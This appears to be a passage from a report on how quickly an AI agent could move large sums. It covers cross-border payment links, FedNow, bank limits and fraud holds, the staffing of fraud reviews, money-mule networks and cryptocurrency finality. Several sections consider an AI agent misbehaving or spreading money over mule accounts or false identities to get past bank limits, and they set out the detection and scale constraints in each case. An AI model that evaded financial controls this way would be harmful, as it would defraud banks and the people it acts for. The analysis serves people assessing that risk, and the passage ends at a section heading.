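Singapore and Thailand linked their payment systems, PayNow and PromptPay, in 2021. Transfers through the link arrive within minutes, while other methods take one or two hours, and sometimes three working days. But customers can send at most 1,000 Singapore dollars (about $743) a day from Singapore or 25,000 baht (about $770) a day from Thailand. At that rate, a customer in Singapore would need more than 18 years to pay for $5 million of machinery. The caps help limit losses from fraud.

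Most existing links connect one pair of countries. India, for instance, connected UPI to Singapore's PayNow in 2023. Linking every pair of n countries takes n(n − 1)/2 links, so five countries need 10 and twenty need 190. Nexus, a project that began at the Bank for International Settlements, would connect each country once to a shared hub, so twenty countries would need twenty connections. The central banks of India, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand have set up a company to run it and, as of October 2025, planned to start in 2027. The euro area's central banks are observing the project and may join.

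Higher limits could eventually make these links useful for large purchases, but the BIS's *Enhancing cross-border payments step by step* (2026) presents them mainly as a way to improve retail payments. The sending bank would still have to screen the payment, and capital controls would still apply.

Swift favours "one-leg-out" arrangements, in which a payment crosses the border over its network and then reaches the recipient through the destination country's instant payment system. Its examples include retail payments that took 15 seconds from Turkey to Spain and 37 seconds from Australia to India. Swift chose these examples to promote its service, so they show what is possible rather than typical. The local system's limit on payment size still applies, which rules out large payments through India's UPI. Stablecoins avoid the chain of correspondent banks, but a supplier that wants bank money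 has to exchange them.

### FedNow and payments abroad

So far, a FedNow payment has been able to involve only two US banks, apart from the Federal Reserve Banks. According to a Federal Reserve staff memo, the Fed limited the service to domestic payments during planning in 2020 so that it could launch on time. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) proposed changing Regulation J, which governs FedNow, to let participants send payments through other intermediaries, such as correspondent banks. Fedwire has allowed this for decades, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed proposes opening FedNow to cross-border payments* (2026).

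The Fed announced its final rule on 1 December, according to Para's *Fed'den para transferinde kritik karar* (2026), a Turkish news report published the next day. The rule takes effect 30 days after publication in the Federal Register, so no earlier than the end of December. Banks may have to wait longer to use it. The Paypers' *FedNow to add cross-border support for US domestic leg* reports that early adopters will test the new message formats before the Fed offers them to everyone, and that the Fed hasn't given a date for this.

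FedNow will handle only the US part of an international payment, and correspondent banks will still handle the rest. On a weekday this may save very little time, since a wire between two US banks often takes only minutes. It could help more at weekends. When a Tokyo bank opens at 9 a.m. on Monday in winter, it is 7 p.m. on Sunday in New York, two hours before Fedwire opens. With FedNow, a US correspondent bank could already have the money and pass on the instruction, if it has staff or software working at that hour.

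Banks and payment companies broadly supported the FedNow cross-border proposal but disagreed about how quickly they could solve the operational and sanctions-screening problems, according to PYMNTS's *FedNow Cross-Border Plan Tests Real-Time Payments Infrastructure*. Screening is hard to combine with instant payment because a person can take hours to resolve a possible match to a foreign name, while the other parties expect an answer within seconds.

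### The same $5 million in two corridors

In this example, a company's agent orders a $5 million payment to a foreign supplier at 10 a.m. New York time on a Thursday. The times are invented. In the fast corridor, or route between two countries, the supplier is in Toronto and accepts US dollars. In the slow one, the supplier is in an Asian country 12 hours ahead of New York, where the bank must check the purpose of the payment and convert the money into local currency. In both cases, the company's bank takes two hours to check the payment before sending it.

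| Stage | Fast corridor | Slow corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Checks by the company's bank | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Correspondent banks | 10 minutes | 3 hours 10 minutes, including a possible sanctions match |
| Waiting for the supplier's bank to open | None | 5 hours 50 minutes |
| Screening and document checks | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Conversion and crediting, including any wait | None | 68 hours |
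| **Total** | **2 hours 30 minutes** | **85 hours** |

The Toronto supplier receives its money at 12.30 p.m. on Thursday. The Asian supplier receives its money at 11 a.m. on Monday, local time. Its bank finishes checking the documents at 3 p.m. on Friday, an hour after its 2 p.m. cutoff for currency conversions, so the payment waits over the weekend. Swift's data would include only 35 of the 85 hours, because it leaves out the weekend and the two hours at the company's bank.

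The bank spent three of the six hours of document checks waiting for papers. If the agent had sent the supplier a complete set in advance, the bank could have finished by noon on Friday and credited the money two hours later. The payment would have taken 16 hours instead of 85.

This advantage disappears if the delay comes from something the agent can't prepare for, such as a government office that has to approve the payment. The agent might then do better to buy from the supplier in Toronto, even at a somewhat higher price.

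## Limits, fraud holds and compliance reviews on outgoing payments

In the last example, both payments spent two hours at the company's own bank before they left. Most payments get through this stage in a second or two, because software does all the checking. If the software stops a payment, the payment has to wait for a person to review it, which can take from a few minutes to several days.

### From "send" to release

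When a customer sends a payment, the bank first authenticates the order by checking whether it came from someone entitled to give it. A person might enter a one-time code or approve the payment in an app. A company's software usually proves its identity with a cryptographic key, which takes milliseconds. An authorised AI agent passes this check as easily as the company's payroll system does.

The bank may also compare the payee's name with the name on the receiving account. Large British banks have done this since 2020, and euro-area banks have had to offer a similar check since October 2025. If the names don't match, the payer gets a warning but can usually go ahead. The US has no national scheme. Wells Fargo's *Global Payments & Liquidity* offers companies a real-time check of who owns an account. But Bank of America's *Online Banking Service Agreement* (2026) warns customers that the receiving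 bank may rely on the account number alone, even if the account belongs to someone other than the named payee.

Software then compares the payment with the account's limits and calculates a fraud score, which estimates how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. The score depends on factors such as the amount, the payee, the device and the account's history. The bank also screens the names in the payment against sanctions lists. These steps often run at the same time, and their order varies between banks. The times below are rough estimates.

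| Step | Usual time | What happens if there is a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Milliseconds for software, up to a minute for a person | Refusal or a further identity check |
| Payee-name check | A few seconds at most | Warning to the payer |
| Customer limits | Milliseconds | Refusal |
| Second approval inside a company | Minutes to days | The payment waits |
| Fraud score | Under a second | Refusal or human review |
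| Sanctions screening | Under a second | Human review, taking hours or days |
| Human review of suspected fraud | Minutes to hours | A hold that can last days |

Instant euro payments leave banks no time to investigate a possible sanctions match. The EU therefore requires banks to check their own customers against EU sanctions lists at least once a day, instead of screening each payment against those lists.

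### Limits on customers' accounts

A velocity limit caps how much, or how often, an account may pay out in a given period. Banks' own limits are often far below those of the payment networks. Bank of America lets a consumer who has just enrolled in Zelle send $1,000 a day, rising to $3,500 after 60 days. A small business can send $2,000 a day at first and $15,000 after 60 days. For the first five days after a customer adds a new recipient, payments to that recipient have a lower cap of $2,000 a day for consumers and $4,000 for small businesses. Because a small business is also limited to $100,000 a month, it would need until the tenth month to pay out $1 million, compared with 67 days under the $15,000 daily limit alone.

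At other US banks, daily consumer limits on Zelle payments range from $500 or less to $10,000 or more, according to Bankrate's *Zelle limits at top banks*. Chase sets the limit for each payment when the customer enters it, based partly on the recipient, according to its *Zelle® Support and FAQs*. Direct, a smaller institution, lists a $10,000 daily limit on external transfers for both personal and business customers in its *Online Transaction Limits*, with a higher monthly limit for businesses.

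British limits tend to be higher. Barclays' *Daily payment limits in Online Banking* lists a limit of £100,000 a day for business customers, with up to £50,000 per payment. Nationwide's *What are payment limits?* gives the same daily limit for current accounts, reduced to £25,000 for payees the customer has never or rarely paid. NatWest International's *Manage your payment limits* lists lower maximums, which customers can reduce further.

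| Bank | Payment type | Personal limit per day | Business limit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | Zelle, after 60 days | $3,500 | $15,000 |
| Direct | External transfers | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| NatWest International | Payments to others | £20,000 | £50,000 |
| Barclays | Online banking | £50,000 | £100,000 |
| Nationwide | Online or app | £100,000, or £25,000 to newer payees | Not listed |

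How much a customer can send also depends on how the bank counts payments. Ulster Bank's *What are the payment limits* says that the bank's personal limit applies per person, not per account, so a second account there doesn't double it. Payments made on a Saturday or Sunday count towards the next working day, so a weekend and the Monday after it share one day's limit.

Large companies negotiate their limits with the bank, and banks don't usually publish the results. Wells Fargo's *Fraud & Security* explains that a company can set wire limits for the whole company, for each account and for each user, and that the bank won't send a payment that exceeds any of them. Raising a limit can take longer than making a payment. According to HSBC's 2020 guidance, *System Administrators*, companies can't increase their daily limit online, and a company that lowers its limit has to send documents to the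 bank to restore it. An AI agent with full access to the online service would still have to wait for the bank to raise the limit.

### FedNow's account activity thresholds

In June 2025 FedNow added its own velocity limit, called an account activity threshold. The sending bank sets a maximum number or total value of payments for a given period, and FedNow rejects any payment that would take an account over it, according to the Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2025). Corporate One's *June 2025 FedNow Service Enhancements* (2025), an interview with a Federal Reserve account manager, says that a bank can set up to 25 such parameters. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow® Service announces new risk mitigation features and $1 million transaction limit* suggests that a bank might set a higher threshold for business customers and a lower one for new accounts.

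FedNow sets some default thresholds when a bank signs up to send payments. The Fed's public procedures leave out the amounts, but *FedNow® Fraud Mitigation Rules Add Account Activity Thresholds* (Kazmi, 2025) gives them as $1 million per 24 hours for consumers and $10 million for businesses and governments. Kazmi works for Alacriti, which sells payment software to banks. Her figures date from before FedNow raised its limit per payment to $10 million, so the defaults may have changed. Banks can also change their own thresholds at any time.

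In the earlier example, an agent sent ten payments of $10 million each in 100 seconds on a Sunday. Under a limit of $10 million per 24 hours, it could send only one a day, and the last would leave nine days after the first.

If checking a payment against the thresholds takes too long, FedNow skips the check, records a warning and continues with the payment. The Federal Reserve Banks describe the thresholds as an addition to a bank's own fraud controls, which the bank still needs.

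### A second person's approval

Many companies require one employee to enter a payment and another to approve it. Wells Fargo (2023) calls this dual custody and tells customers to use separate devices, because the control doesn't work if both users share one. Metro Bank's *Transaction Approval* describes settings that require approval from no other users, one other user or two others. HSBC offers up to three levels of approval.

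An agent that has only the first employee's access can prepare a payment but can't release it. The delay depends on the second employee, who may approve the payment within minutes or may be away until Monday. If a proper review takes three minutes, one person can approve 160 payments in an eight-hour day. An agent that prepares 1,000 payments in an hour creates more than six days of work for the approver, who may start approving them without reading them. Requiring approval only for large payments or new payees would keep the queue shorter.

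### Why a bank can't review everything

Suppose a bank handles N payments a day and flags a share f of them for review. If each review takes t hours and a reviewer spends h hours a day on this work, the bank needs

reviewers = N × f × t / h

In an example with invented but plausible figures, a bank handles 10 million payments a day and flags 0.1% of them, which produces 10,000 alerts. If each review takes 15 minutes and each reviewer works on reviews for six hours a day, the bank needs about 417 reviewers. Reviewing every payment would take about 417,000 reviewers, more people than any US bank employs.

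Most alerts will be false alarms, because fraud is rare. Suppose a bank handles 10 million payments a day and one in 20,000 is fraudulent, which makes 500 frauds a day. If its software raises 10,000 alerts and catches 300 of those frauds, the other 9,700 alerts concern honest payments, so 97% of alerts are false. But only about 0.1% of honest payments trigger an alert. People use "false-positive rate" for both figures, so it is worth checking which one a bank or software vendor means.

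Flagging more payments soon becomes expensive. If the bank flagged 1% of payments and caught 400 of the 500 frauds, it would need about 4,170 reviewers, an increase of 3,750 to catch another 100 frauds a day.

Banks often review money-laundering alerts after the payment has gone. In a survey published in 2018 by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, 19 banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 suspicious-activity reports, so about 4% of alerts led to a report. The institute wanted lighter reporting duties, and not every report concerns a real crime, but the result is consistent with the arithmetic above.

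With so few reviewers, it makes sense for a bank to concentrate on the payments that could lose the most. If a review costs c, the payment is worth V and the chance of fraud is p, a review that would reliably prevent the loss is worthwhile when

p × V > c

Suppose that 20% of frauds, but only 0.1% of honest payments, look very unusual for the account. The odds of fraud for such a payment are 200 times as high, at about 1 in 100 instead of about 1 in 20,000. The table uses an assumed cost of $20 per review.

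| Payment | Assumed chance of fraud | Expected loss | Worth a $20 review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 to a friend | 1 in 20,000 | Half a cent | No |
| $5 million to a supplier the company has paid monthly for years | 1 in 1 million | $5 | No |
| $5 million to a new payee, unlike anything in the account's history | 1 in 100 | $50,000 | Yes |

The expected loss on one of the two $5 million payments is 10,000 times that on the other. This may partly explain why Nilsson and colleagues found no correlation between payment size and speed. Many large payments are routine for the companies that make them. A new company, or an agent that suddenly starts buying machinery for an established one, shouldn't expect the same treatment.

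Even in the last row, 99 out of 100 such payments are legitimate. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) similarly tells banks that an unusual payment isn't necessarily suspicious and should at first lead only to further enquiry.

AI agents could make it harder for banks to judge which account activity is unusual. KPMG's *Your money, their agent* argues that agents may split activity into thousands of small steps at all hours, while banks have tuned their monitoring to human behaviour. Its warning signs include round-the-clock activity and a sudden burst of payments soon after an account opens, but an honest company's purchasing agent might show both. If agents become common, banks will have to learn what normal agent activity looks like or accept many more false alarms. The paper offers no measurements, and KPMG sells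 advice on the subject.

### How long a bank may hold a payment

British banks generally used to have to carry out valid payment orders, though they could warn the customer about possible fraud (Evans and Patel, 2024, *Amendments to the Payment Services Regulations to combat Authorised Push Payment Fraud*). The money had to arrive by the end of the next business day (EMM Legal, *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time*).

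Since 30 October 2024, a bank that suspects fraud has been able to hold a payment until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order. For example, it can hold an order received on a Friday until the following Thursday night. The bank must have reasonable grounds for suspicion by the end of the next business day after receiving the order. It may use the delay only to contact the payer or others who can help it decide, such as the police, and must release the payment as soon as it is satisfied that the payment is not fraudulent.

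The rule covers only sterling payments within the UK, and all but the smallest companies can agree with their bank that it won't apply to them. A bank can use it only if it suspects fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, such as a criminal who tricked a company's agent into paying a false invoice. If the agent bought too much by mistake, the bank would instead have to rely on the account's limits and its contract with the company.

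A bank that delays a payment has to cover any interest and charges that result, but not wider losses such as a missed investment. A wrongly delayed purchase could therefore cost the company much more than it costs the bank.

In the euro area, a bank generally has to either release or refuse a doubtful instant payment, because the ten-second deadline leaves no time for human review. EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 on a new payments regulation with stronger duties to stop suspicious transactions, but it won't apply before late 2027.

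US banks have no equivalent four-day rule for ordinary payments and rely largely on their contracts. Bank of America reserves the right to delay or block a Zelle transfer over suspected fraud, and can hold the money while it verifies the details.

Some Asian countries impose delays automatically. Since October 2025, Singapore's main retail banks have refused digital transfers, or held them for 24 hours, if they would take more than half the money out of an account of S$50,000 or more within a day. In South Korea, someone who receives a transfer of at least 1 million won (roughly $700) has to wait 30 minutes before withdrawing the money from a cash machine.

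Sanctions work differently from these holds. If a payment actually involves a sanctioned party, a US bank must refuse it or freeze the money, depending on the sanctions. Frozen money stays frozen until the government permits its release or lifts the sanctions, which can take years.

### Reports that come after the payment

A bank files a suspicious-activity report to tell the authorities that it suspects a crime. In the US, the bank generally has 30 days to file one after it detects the suspicious facts, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. Filing a report doesn't stop the payment, which may have gone through weeks earlier. At $2 million a day, an agent could spend $60 million in those 30 days.

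Investigators can still use the reports to connect accounts at different banks. But US financial firms filed about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year, or roughly 12,600 a day, so an investigator is unlikely to read any particular one quickly. Banks also aren't allowed to tell customers about the reports, so a company whose agent is misbehaving might not learn from its bank that one was filed.

In Britain, a report can also delay a payment. A bank that suspects it is handling criminal money can ask the National Crime Agency for a defence against money laundering, which is in effect permission to make the payment. The agency has seven working days to refuse. If it refuses, the bank can't safely make the payment for up to another 31 days, and a court can extend that period. The Financial Conduct Authority tells banks to assess their duty to report separately from their power to hold a payment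 for four days, because the legal tests are different.

### How much fraud banks stop

British banks prevented £1.45 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2024, about 67% of the amount that criminals attempted to steal, according to the trade body UK Finance. Unauthorised fraud means payments the customer didn't approve, and much of it involves cards, so the 67% figure is a poor guide to how often banks would stop an AI agent acting with the customer's approval. The figure also depends on banks recognising the fraud they stopped. British customers lost another £451 million that year to scams in which they approved the payment themselves.

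Banks already use machine learning to score payments, and there is some evidence that sharing data between banks would make it more effective. In 2025 Project Hertha, run by the Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of England, tested AI on simulated payments between accounts at many banks. When banks also had a view of the whole payment system, they found 12% more accounts involved in financial crime than they found alone. For previously unseen patterns of crime, the improvement was 26%. The gains might be smaller in practice, because the researchers knew which simulated accounts were criminal, whereas a real bank often never finds out.

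AI has also made criminals' fraud both convincing and cheap, according to Laura Spiekerman of the fraud-prevention firm Alloy in Axios' *AI's threat to your money*. Her company has a commercial interest in that claim, but there have been serious cases. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with deepfakes of the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues, and made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about $25 million).

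Stronger authentication probably wouldn't have prevented the loss at Arup, since the employee was authorized to make payments. Juan Pablo Ortega of the payments company Yuno recommends a second verification for large payments. This would have helped Arup only if someone had contacted the real finance chief outside the video call.

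## Spreading money over many accounts

A bank's daily limit caps what one account or one customer can pay out, so a group of accounts can pay out more than any of them could alone. If N accounts can each pay out L a day, together they can pass at most

C = N × L

Spreading money over many accounts does little to raise one customer's transfer limit, since banks often apply limits per customer rather than per account. To multiply the limit, an AI would need accounts held by other people or under false identities. An established company has no reason to do this, because it can send $10 million in a single wire. Moving that much in a day through accounts with a $5,000 daily limit would take 2,000 accounts. Networks of accounts are therefore mostly used to move stolen money, and most of the evidence about them comes from police and banks' fraud teams.

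### How many accounts a given rate takes

Banks close the accounts they catch. If accounts survive for d days on average, a network of N accounts has to replace N/d of them every day to keep paying out at the same rate. The table assumes each account can pay out $5,000 a day. That limit and both survival times are invented.

| Money moved per day | Accounts in use | New accounts a day if each lasts 5 days | New accounts a day if each lasts 30 days |
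|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 200 | 40 | 7 |
| $100 million | 20,000 | 4,000 | 667 |

An account with a daily limit of L that lasts d days moves L × d before the bank closes it. At $5,000 a day for five days, that is $25,000. Moving a total of A uses up A / (L × d) accounts. If the bank catches accounts twice as fast, the network uses up twice as many. Halving the limit would have the same effect, but it would also restrict honest customers.

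The table shows the minimum number of accounts needed at the assumed limit. Criminals often pass money through several accounts in a row, and each dollar then uses up part of the limit at every one. With k accounts in each chain, at most N × L / k comes out at the end, so moving $100 million a day through chains of three would take 60,000 accounts. Making a large purchase from many accounts is also difficult, because a machinery supplier expects one payment from its customer, and thousands of small transfers from strangers would look very odd. If the money is first gathered in one account, that account's limit applies to the payment.

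### Who holds the accounts

Many money mules are students, immigrants or people short of money, and some don't know that the money they move comes from crime, according to *Police Arrest 1800 in Major Money Laundering Crackdown*, Infosecurity Magazine's report on a 2021 European operation. Traffickers force some people to take part, and romance fraudsters trick others into it, according to Westmore and Owen's *Following the Fraud* (2025).

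People under 30 accounted for 57% of mule cases in Britain in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026*. But *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a detection model at the Singapore bank OCBC gave older customers higher risk scores, so a profile of mules from one country may mislead a bank in another.

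Westmore and Owen give the most detailed picture of what happens to the money. Lloyds Bank, which funded their research, supplied data on £7.2 million that left known mule accounts over eight weeks in mid-2024. Nearly 28% of the money received left within 15 minutes and another 25% within an hour. Less than 15% was still there after a day. Most of the sums were small. Onward transfers by Faster Payments averaged £532, and debit-card payments averaged £107. The sample averages about £129,000 a day, roughly a sixth of the $1 million in the table, though Lloyds presumably had mules it didn't know about.

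About 60% of the accounts were more than a year old. Stricter checks on new customers can do little about these accounts, so banks have to detect changes in existing customers' behaviour.

There is little evidence on how long the accounts last. Avilared, a Spanish local news site, reports that the fraudsters in one case used their accounts intensively for a few days, before anyone could trace or block them. This roughly matches the five days in the table, but one case can't establish an average.

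The share that mules keep is also unclear. Westmore and Owen say fees reduce what reaches the fraudster but give no percentage, and mules seem to spend some of the money on food, drink and taxis. If each mule kept 10%, a chain of three would deliver about 73% (0.9³) of the original sum.

Running a network of accounts takes a lot of human work. In July 2026 Spanish police announced that they had broken up a network with more than 800 bank accounts. Infobae's *Cae una red que se apropió de 140 millones por fraude informático* (2026) reports that mules travelled to Spain from other European countries to set up companies and then open accounts. "Mule herders" managed the foreign front people, 67 of whom police had identified. Police also seized more than 170 phones that the group had used for thousands of transfers.

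Over €94 million went through this network, or about €117,500 per account. That is several times the $25,000 in the example above, perhaps because company accounts have higher limits. Infobae gives no period for the €94 million, but if it moved over one year, the average was about €260,000 a day.

### What the official counts measure

Nobody knows how many mule accounts exist, and the published counts measure different things. Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* counts cases that British firms file in a shared fraud database. INTERPOL's *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust* (2026) counts accounts that police and banks blocked during one operation. Știrile ProTV's *Operațiune Europol în 31 de țări, inclusiv România* reports the results of a week when Europol, the EU's police agency, helped investigators trace criminal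 assets.

| Source | Place and period | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Cifas | UK, 2025 | Over 22,000 cases in a new money-mule category |
| Cifas | UK, first half of 2026 | Over 13,000 mule-linked cases |
| INTERPOL | 97 countries, 15 January to 30 April 2026 | 31,014 bank accounts blocked |
| Știrile ProTV | 31 countries, 19 to 22 May 2026 | 884 bank accounts identified |

The British figure for the first half of 2026 was 69% higher than a year earlier. Infosecurity Magazine notes that part of that rise comes from better detection and the new filing category. Filings also miss many accounts. *'Money mule' cases jump as young account holders targeted* (Browning, 2024) reports that Lloyds alone had identified more than 160,000 mule accounts in six years. That is about 27,000 a year, more than all Cifas members together filed under the new category in 2025.

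INTERPOL's operation included the United States and much of Asia, but its total isn't broken down by country. That total averages about 293 blocked accounts a day. A network moving $100 million a day through accounts that last five days would need nearly 14 times that many new accounts every day. Police don't block every mule account, but a network of that size would be enormous compared with known cases.

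The AI would also need many recruiters. In a 2021 operation, European police identified 18,351 mules and 324 recruiters, or about 57 mules per recruiter (European Banking Federation, 2021). In 2023 the ratio was about 23 to one, based on figures in the European Banking Federation's *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules*. At those ratios, 20,000 mules would need between about 350 and 880 recruiters. The real number could be higher, because mules are probably easier to catch than recruiters.

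### How banks find a network

Each transfer in a mule network can look ordinary, so investigators look at what the accounts have in common. *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* (Ahmad and Deodhar, 2026), which uses an Indian dataset, points to shared addresses, shared counterparties and the pattern of activity over time. Warning signs can include several customers using the same phone or paying the same unfamiliar recipient, money leaving an account almost as soon as it arrives, or a quiet account suddenly becoming busy.

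None of these signs proves anything alone. Families share tablets, landlords receive money from many tenants, and plenty of people pay their rent on the day their wages arrive. A bank learns more from several signs together, but Ahmad and Deodhar say that most systems in use still rely on fixed rules.

One suspicious account can lead investigators to many others. The Spanish case began with nine people and 19 companies whose business looked like money laundering. Police then traced the wider network using bank records, company registrations, account-opening procedures, surveillance and wiretaps, according to Help Net Security's *Spanish police dismantle €140 million cybercrime network* (2026). But most of the money had gone by then, and police froze only €3 million, about 2% of the €140 million that the group allegedly stole.

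A bank has more trouble detecting a scheme that uses accounts at several banks, because it sees only its own customers' side of the payments. In the simulation for the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha*, a view of the whole payment system helped most with complex schemes involving many accounts at many banks, and it doubled accuracy for some schemes. Spreading money over more banks can therefore make a scheme easier to detect for someone who can see the whole system.

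The simulation left out business accounts, which the Spanish network used heavily. Using payment-system data, a model trained on confirmed cases found 39% of the simulated illicit accounts, while one that only looked for unusual patterns found 6%. If AI agents ran networks in a new way, banks might therefore struggle to detect them until they had confirmed some cases.

### A detection system in use

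OCBC has tried a newer system on real customers. Zhang and colleagues at the bank trained a model on 280 features of each customer's account and transactions, such as the share of incoming money that goes straight out again and whether the customer has links to people the bank has already reported. A language model then writes a short explanation of each alert for the analyst who reviews it.

| | Old rules | New model |
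|---|---|---|
| Alerts a month | 211 | 302 |
| Share confirmed as mules | 61% | 89% |
| Confirmed mules a month (calculated) | About 129 | About 269 |

The new system roughly doubled the number of money mules found, but this result comes from one month at one bank. The analysts who confirmed the alerts had also read the software's reasons for suspecting the customer, which may have influenced them. In a test on earlier cases, the model missed about one mule in five. That test covered only customers whom analysts had already reviewed, so it doesn't show how many mules the bank misses overall.

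Staff time still limits the system. The model scores between 20,000 and 30,000 cases a week, but the three analysts can investigate only about 100. A sudden increase in mule accounts at one bank could leave many of those accounts waiting for review.

### What AI could change

Running a mule network involves a lot of clerical work, which AI could make cheaper. Software can exchange messages with thousands of people at once and track who holds what. Europol expects online fraud to outgrow other organised crime because AI is accelerating it, according to Spain in English (2026). AI would change mule networks more if it could reliably open accounts under false identities, because they would then need far fewer willing people. Cifas reports growing concern about synthetic identities and AI-enabled impersonation, but that doesn't show how often these methods succeed.

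Faster transfers would matter much less. More than half of the money in the Lloyds data had already left within an hour. An agent that moved it in seconds would shorten each step, but the accounts could still pay out only N × L a day.

Recruitment is harder to speed up, because people take time to persuade. The Brussels Times' *Spain arrests dozen suspects in scheme abusing Ukrainian refugee women* describes a gang that used software to place bets on a large scale but still sent women to Spain and had someone accompany them while they opened accounts. Police identified 55 victims, and the authorities froze, identified or blocked 153 accounts.

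More accounts also mean more chances of discovery. Suppose that each account has a chance q of exposing the whole network on any given day, and that these chances are independent. The chance that the network stays hidden for t days is then

(1 − q)^(N × t)

If q is 0.1%, a network of 200 accounts has about an 18% chance of exposure each day, and one of 20,000 would almost certainly be exposed on the first day. These estimates probably overstate how quickly real networks are exposed, because banks often close one account without finding the rest, and investigators take time to follow the links. The investigation into the gang that exploited Ukrainian women, for example, lasted two years.

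Traceability is therefore weak protection against a scheme that needs only a few days. At $1 million a day, easier coordination could make a real difference, since the 200 accounts required are well within the size of known networks. At $100 million a day, the scheme would have to find thousands of new account holders every day while banks and police tracked down the old ones. This would be plausible only if AI removed most of the human work rather than just organising it better.

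Cryptocurrency wallets don't have a bank's daily limit. INTERPOL describes a Thai case in which a 20-year-old suspect's wallet handled more than $122.5 million in ten months, an average of about $400,000 a day.

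## Cryptocurrency as a faster channel

Cryptocurrency networks operate every day of the year, and sending $100 million takes no longer than sending $100. But most sellers of expensive goods want bank money, so somebody has to exchange the cryptocurrency for it, which usually takes much longer than sending it.

### How certain a Bitcoin payment is

A blockchain is a record of transactions with copies on many computers. On Bitcoin, computers called miners compete to add the next block of transactions, and one succeeds about every ten minutes on average. Each block builds on the one before it, so to change an old payment, an attacker would have to redo the block containing it and every later block, and overtake the rest of the network while it keeps adding more.

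A Bitcoin payment therefore gets steadily harder to reverse but, unlike a Fedwire payment, never becomes final by rule. A buyer could cheat a seller by paying and collecting the goods while secretly building another version of the chain in which the coins went somewhere else. If the secret version grows longer than the public one, the network adopts it and the seller's payment disappears. Buyers can take back only their own payments this way, not other people's coins.

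Nakamoto's *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper that proposed the system, estimates the chance that such an attack succeeds. Let q be the attacker's share of the computing power, p = 1 − q the share of the honest miners, and z the number of blocks the seller waits for. While the honest miners find z blocks, the attacker finds on average

λ = z × q / p

and the chance of a reversal is

P = 1 − Σ (λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!) × (1 − (q/p)^(z−k)), summed over k from 0 to z

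The first factor in the sum is the chance that the attacker has found exactly k blocks by then. The term (q/p)^(z−k) is the chance of ever catching up from z − k blocks behind.

For an attacker with 10% of the computing power and a seller who waits for six blocks, λ is 6 × 0.1/0.9, or about 0.67. There is a 51% chance that the attacker has found no blocks, in which case the chance of catching up is about 1 in 531,000. Nearly three quarters of the risk comes from the rare cases in which the attacker has found four, five or six blocks. The total probability, P, is 0.0002428, or about 1 in 4,100.

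Nakamoto's estimate is somewhat too low because it assumes that honest miners take exactly the average time to find their blocks. *A Combinatorial-Probabilistic Analysis of Bitcoin Attacks* (Georgiadis and Zeilberger, 2018) credits Meni Rosenfeld with the exact formula, which gives about 1 in 1,700 for the same attacker. The attacker's share of mining power matters much more than this correction. By Nakamoto's figures, getting the risk below 0.1% takes five blocks against an attacker with 10% of the power, 24 blocks (about four hours) against one with 30%, and 340 blocks (more than two days) against one with 45%.

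An AI agent that does no mining can't reverse a payment, but recipients can't tell whether a payer is mining, so they make everyone wait. The exchange Kraken credits bitcoin after four confirmations, or about 40 minutes, according to its *Cryptocurrency deposit processing times* (2025). The block containing the payment counts as the first confirmation. Because blocks arrive at random, four of them take more than an hour about 15% of the time.

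### Declared finality on Ethereum and Solana

Ethereum has a definite point of finality. Its blocks come from validators, who put up ether, the network's currency, as a deposit and vote on which blocks to keep. A round of voting lasts 32 slots of 12 seconds each, and finality takes two rounds:

2 × 32 × 12 = 768 seconds

A typical payment falls in the middle of a round and waits another half round, which brings the average wait to 960 seconds, or 16 minutes. Edgington, who coordinates Ethereum's work on faster finality, explains that once the wait makes a block final, nobody can undo it as long as attackers hold less than a third of the deposits, and that attackers with more than a third would lose almost 13 million ether if they created two conflicting histories.

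*Single slot finality*, a page on Ethereum's website, says the network settled on a finality time of about 15 minutes so that ordinary home computers could keep up with the votes. A new rule can confirm a block in about 13 seconds when the network runs smoothly, but without the full guarantee of finality. Edgington hopes to cut finality to about ten seconds, in steps that may begin in 2027. Ethereum's next upgrade focuses on other changes and still had no launch date in late November, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026).

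Solana, a rival network, changed its voting system on 21 October 2026. Its developer Anza says the change cut finality from 12.8 seconds to about 150 milliseconds, according to The Block's *Anza's Alpenglow goes live on Solana, cutting finality to 150 milliseconds* (2026). Crypto Valley Journal's *Solana Alpenglow upgrade to cut finality to 150 milliseconds* notes that Solana describes the figure as an expectation, which the network still had to meet under real load.

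The recipient decides how long to wait, and may wait for less or more time than finality takes. The last column uses Kraken's figure for bitcoin, an older list from the stablecoin issuer Circle (*Blockchain Confirmations*) for Tron, and *Why isn't my USDC deposit showing up*, from the crypto finance firm Galaxy, for the other two.

| Network | Average time to finality | When a company credits a deposit |
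|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | None by rule; a block every 10 minutes | About 40 minutes |
| Ethereum | 16 minutes | 5 to 15 minutes |
| Tron | About 1 minute | About 1 minute |
| Solana | About 150 milliseconds (expected) | 1 to 2 minutes |

Galaxy's customers could still wait a minute or two for a Solana deposit even if the network took no time. Making Solana's finality 85 times faster saves them less than 13 seconds.

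Stablecoins move at the speed of the network they are on. Circle's dollar token, USDC, exists on many networks, and Circle runs a service for moving it between them. According to Edgington, a transfer out of Ethereum takes about 15 minutes if it waits for finality. A faster version takes about 20 seconds, but Circle charges a fee and caps the total amount that can be in transit, because it would bear the loss if Ethereum reversed a block.

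### From tokens to bank money

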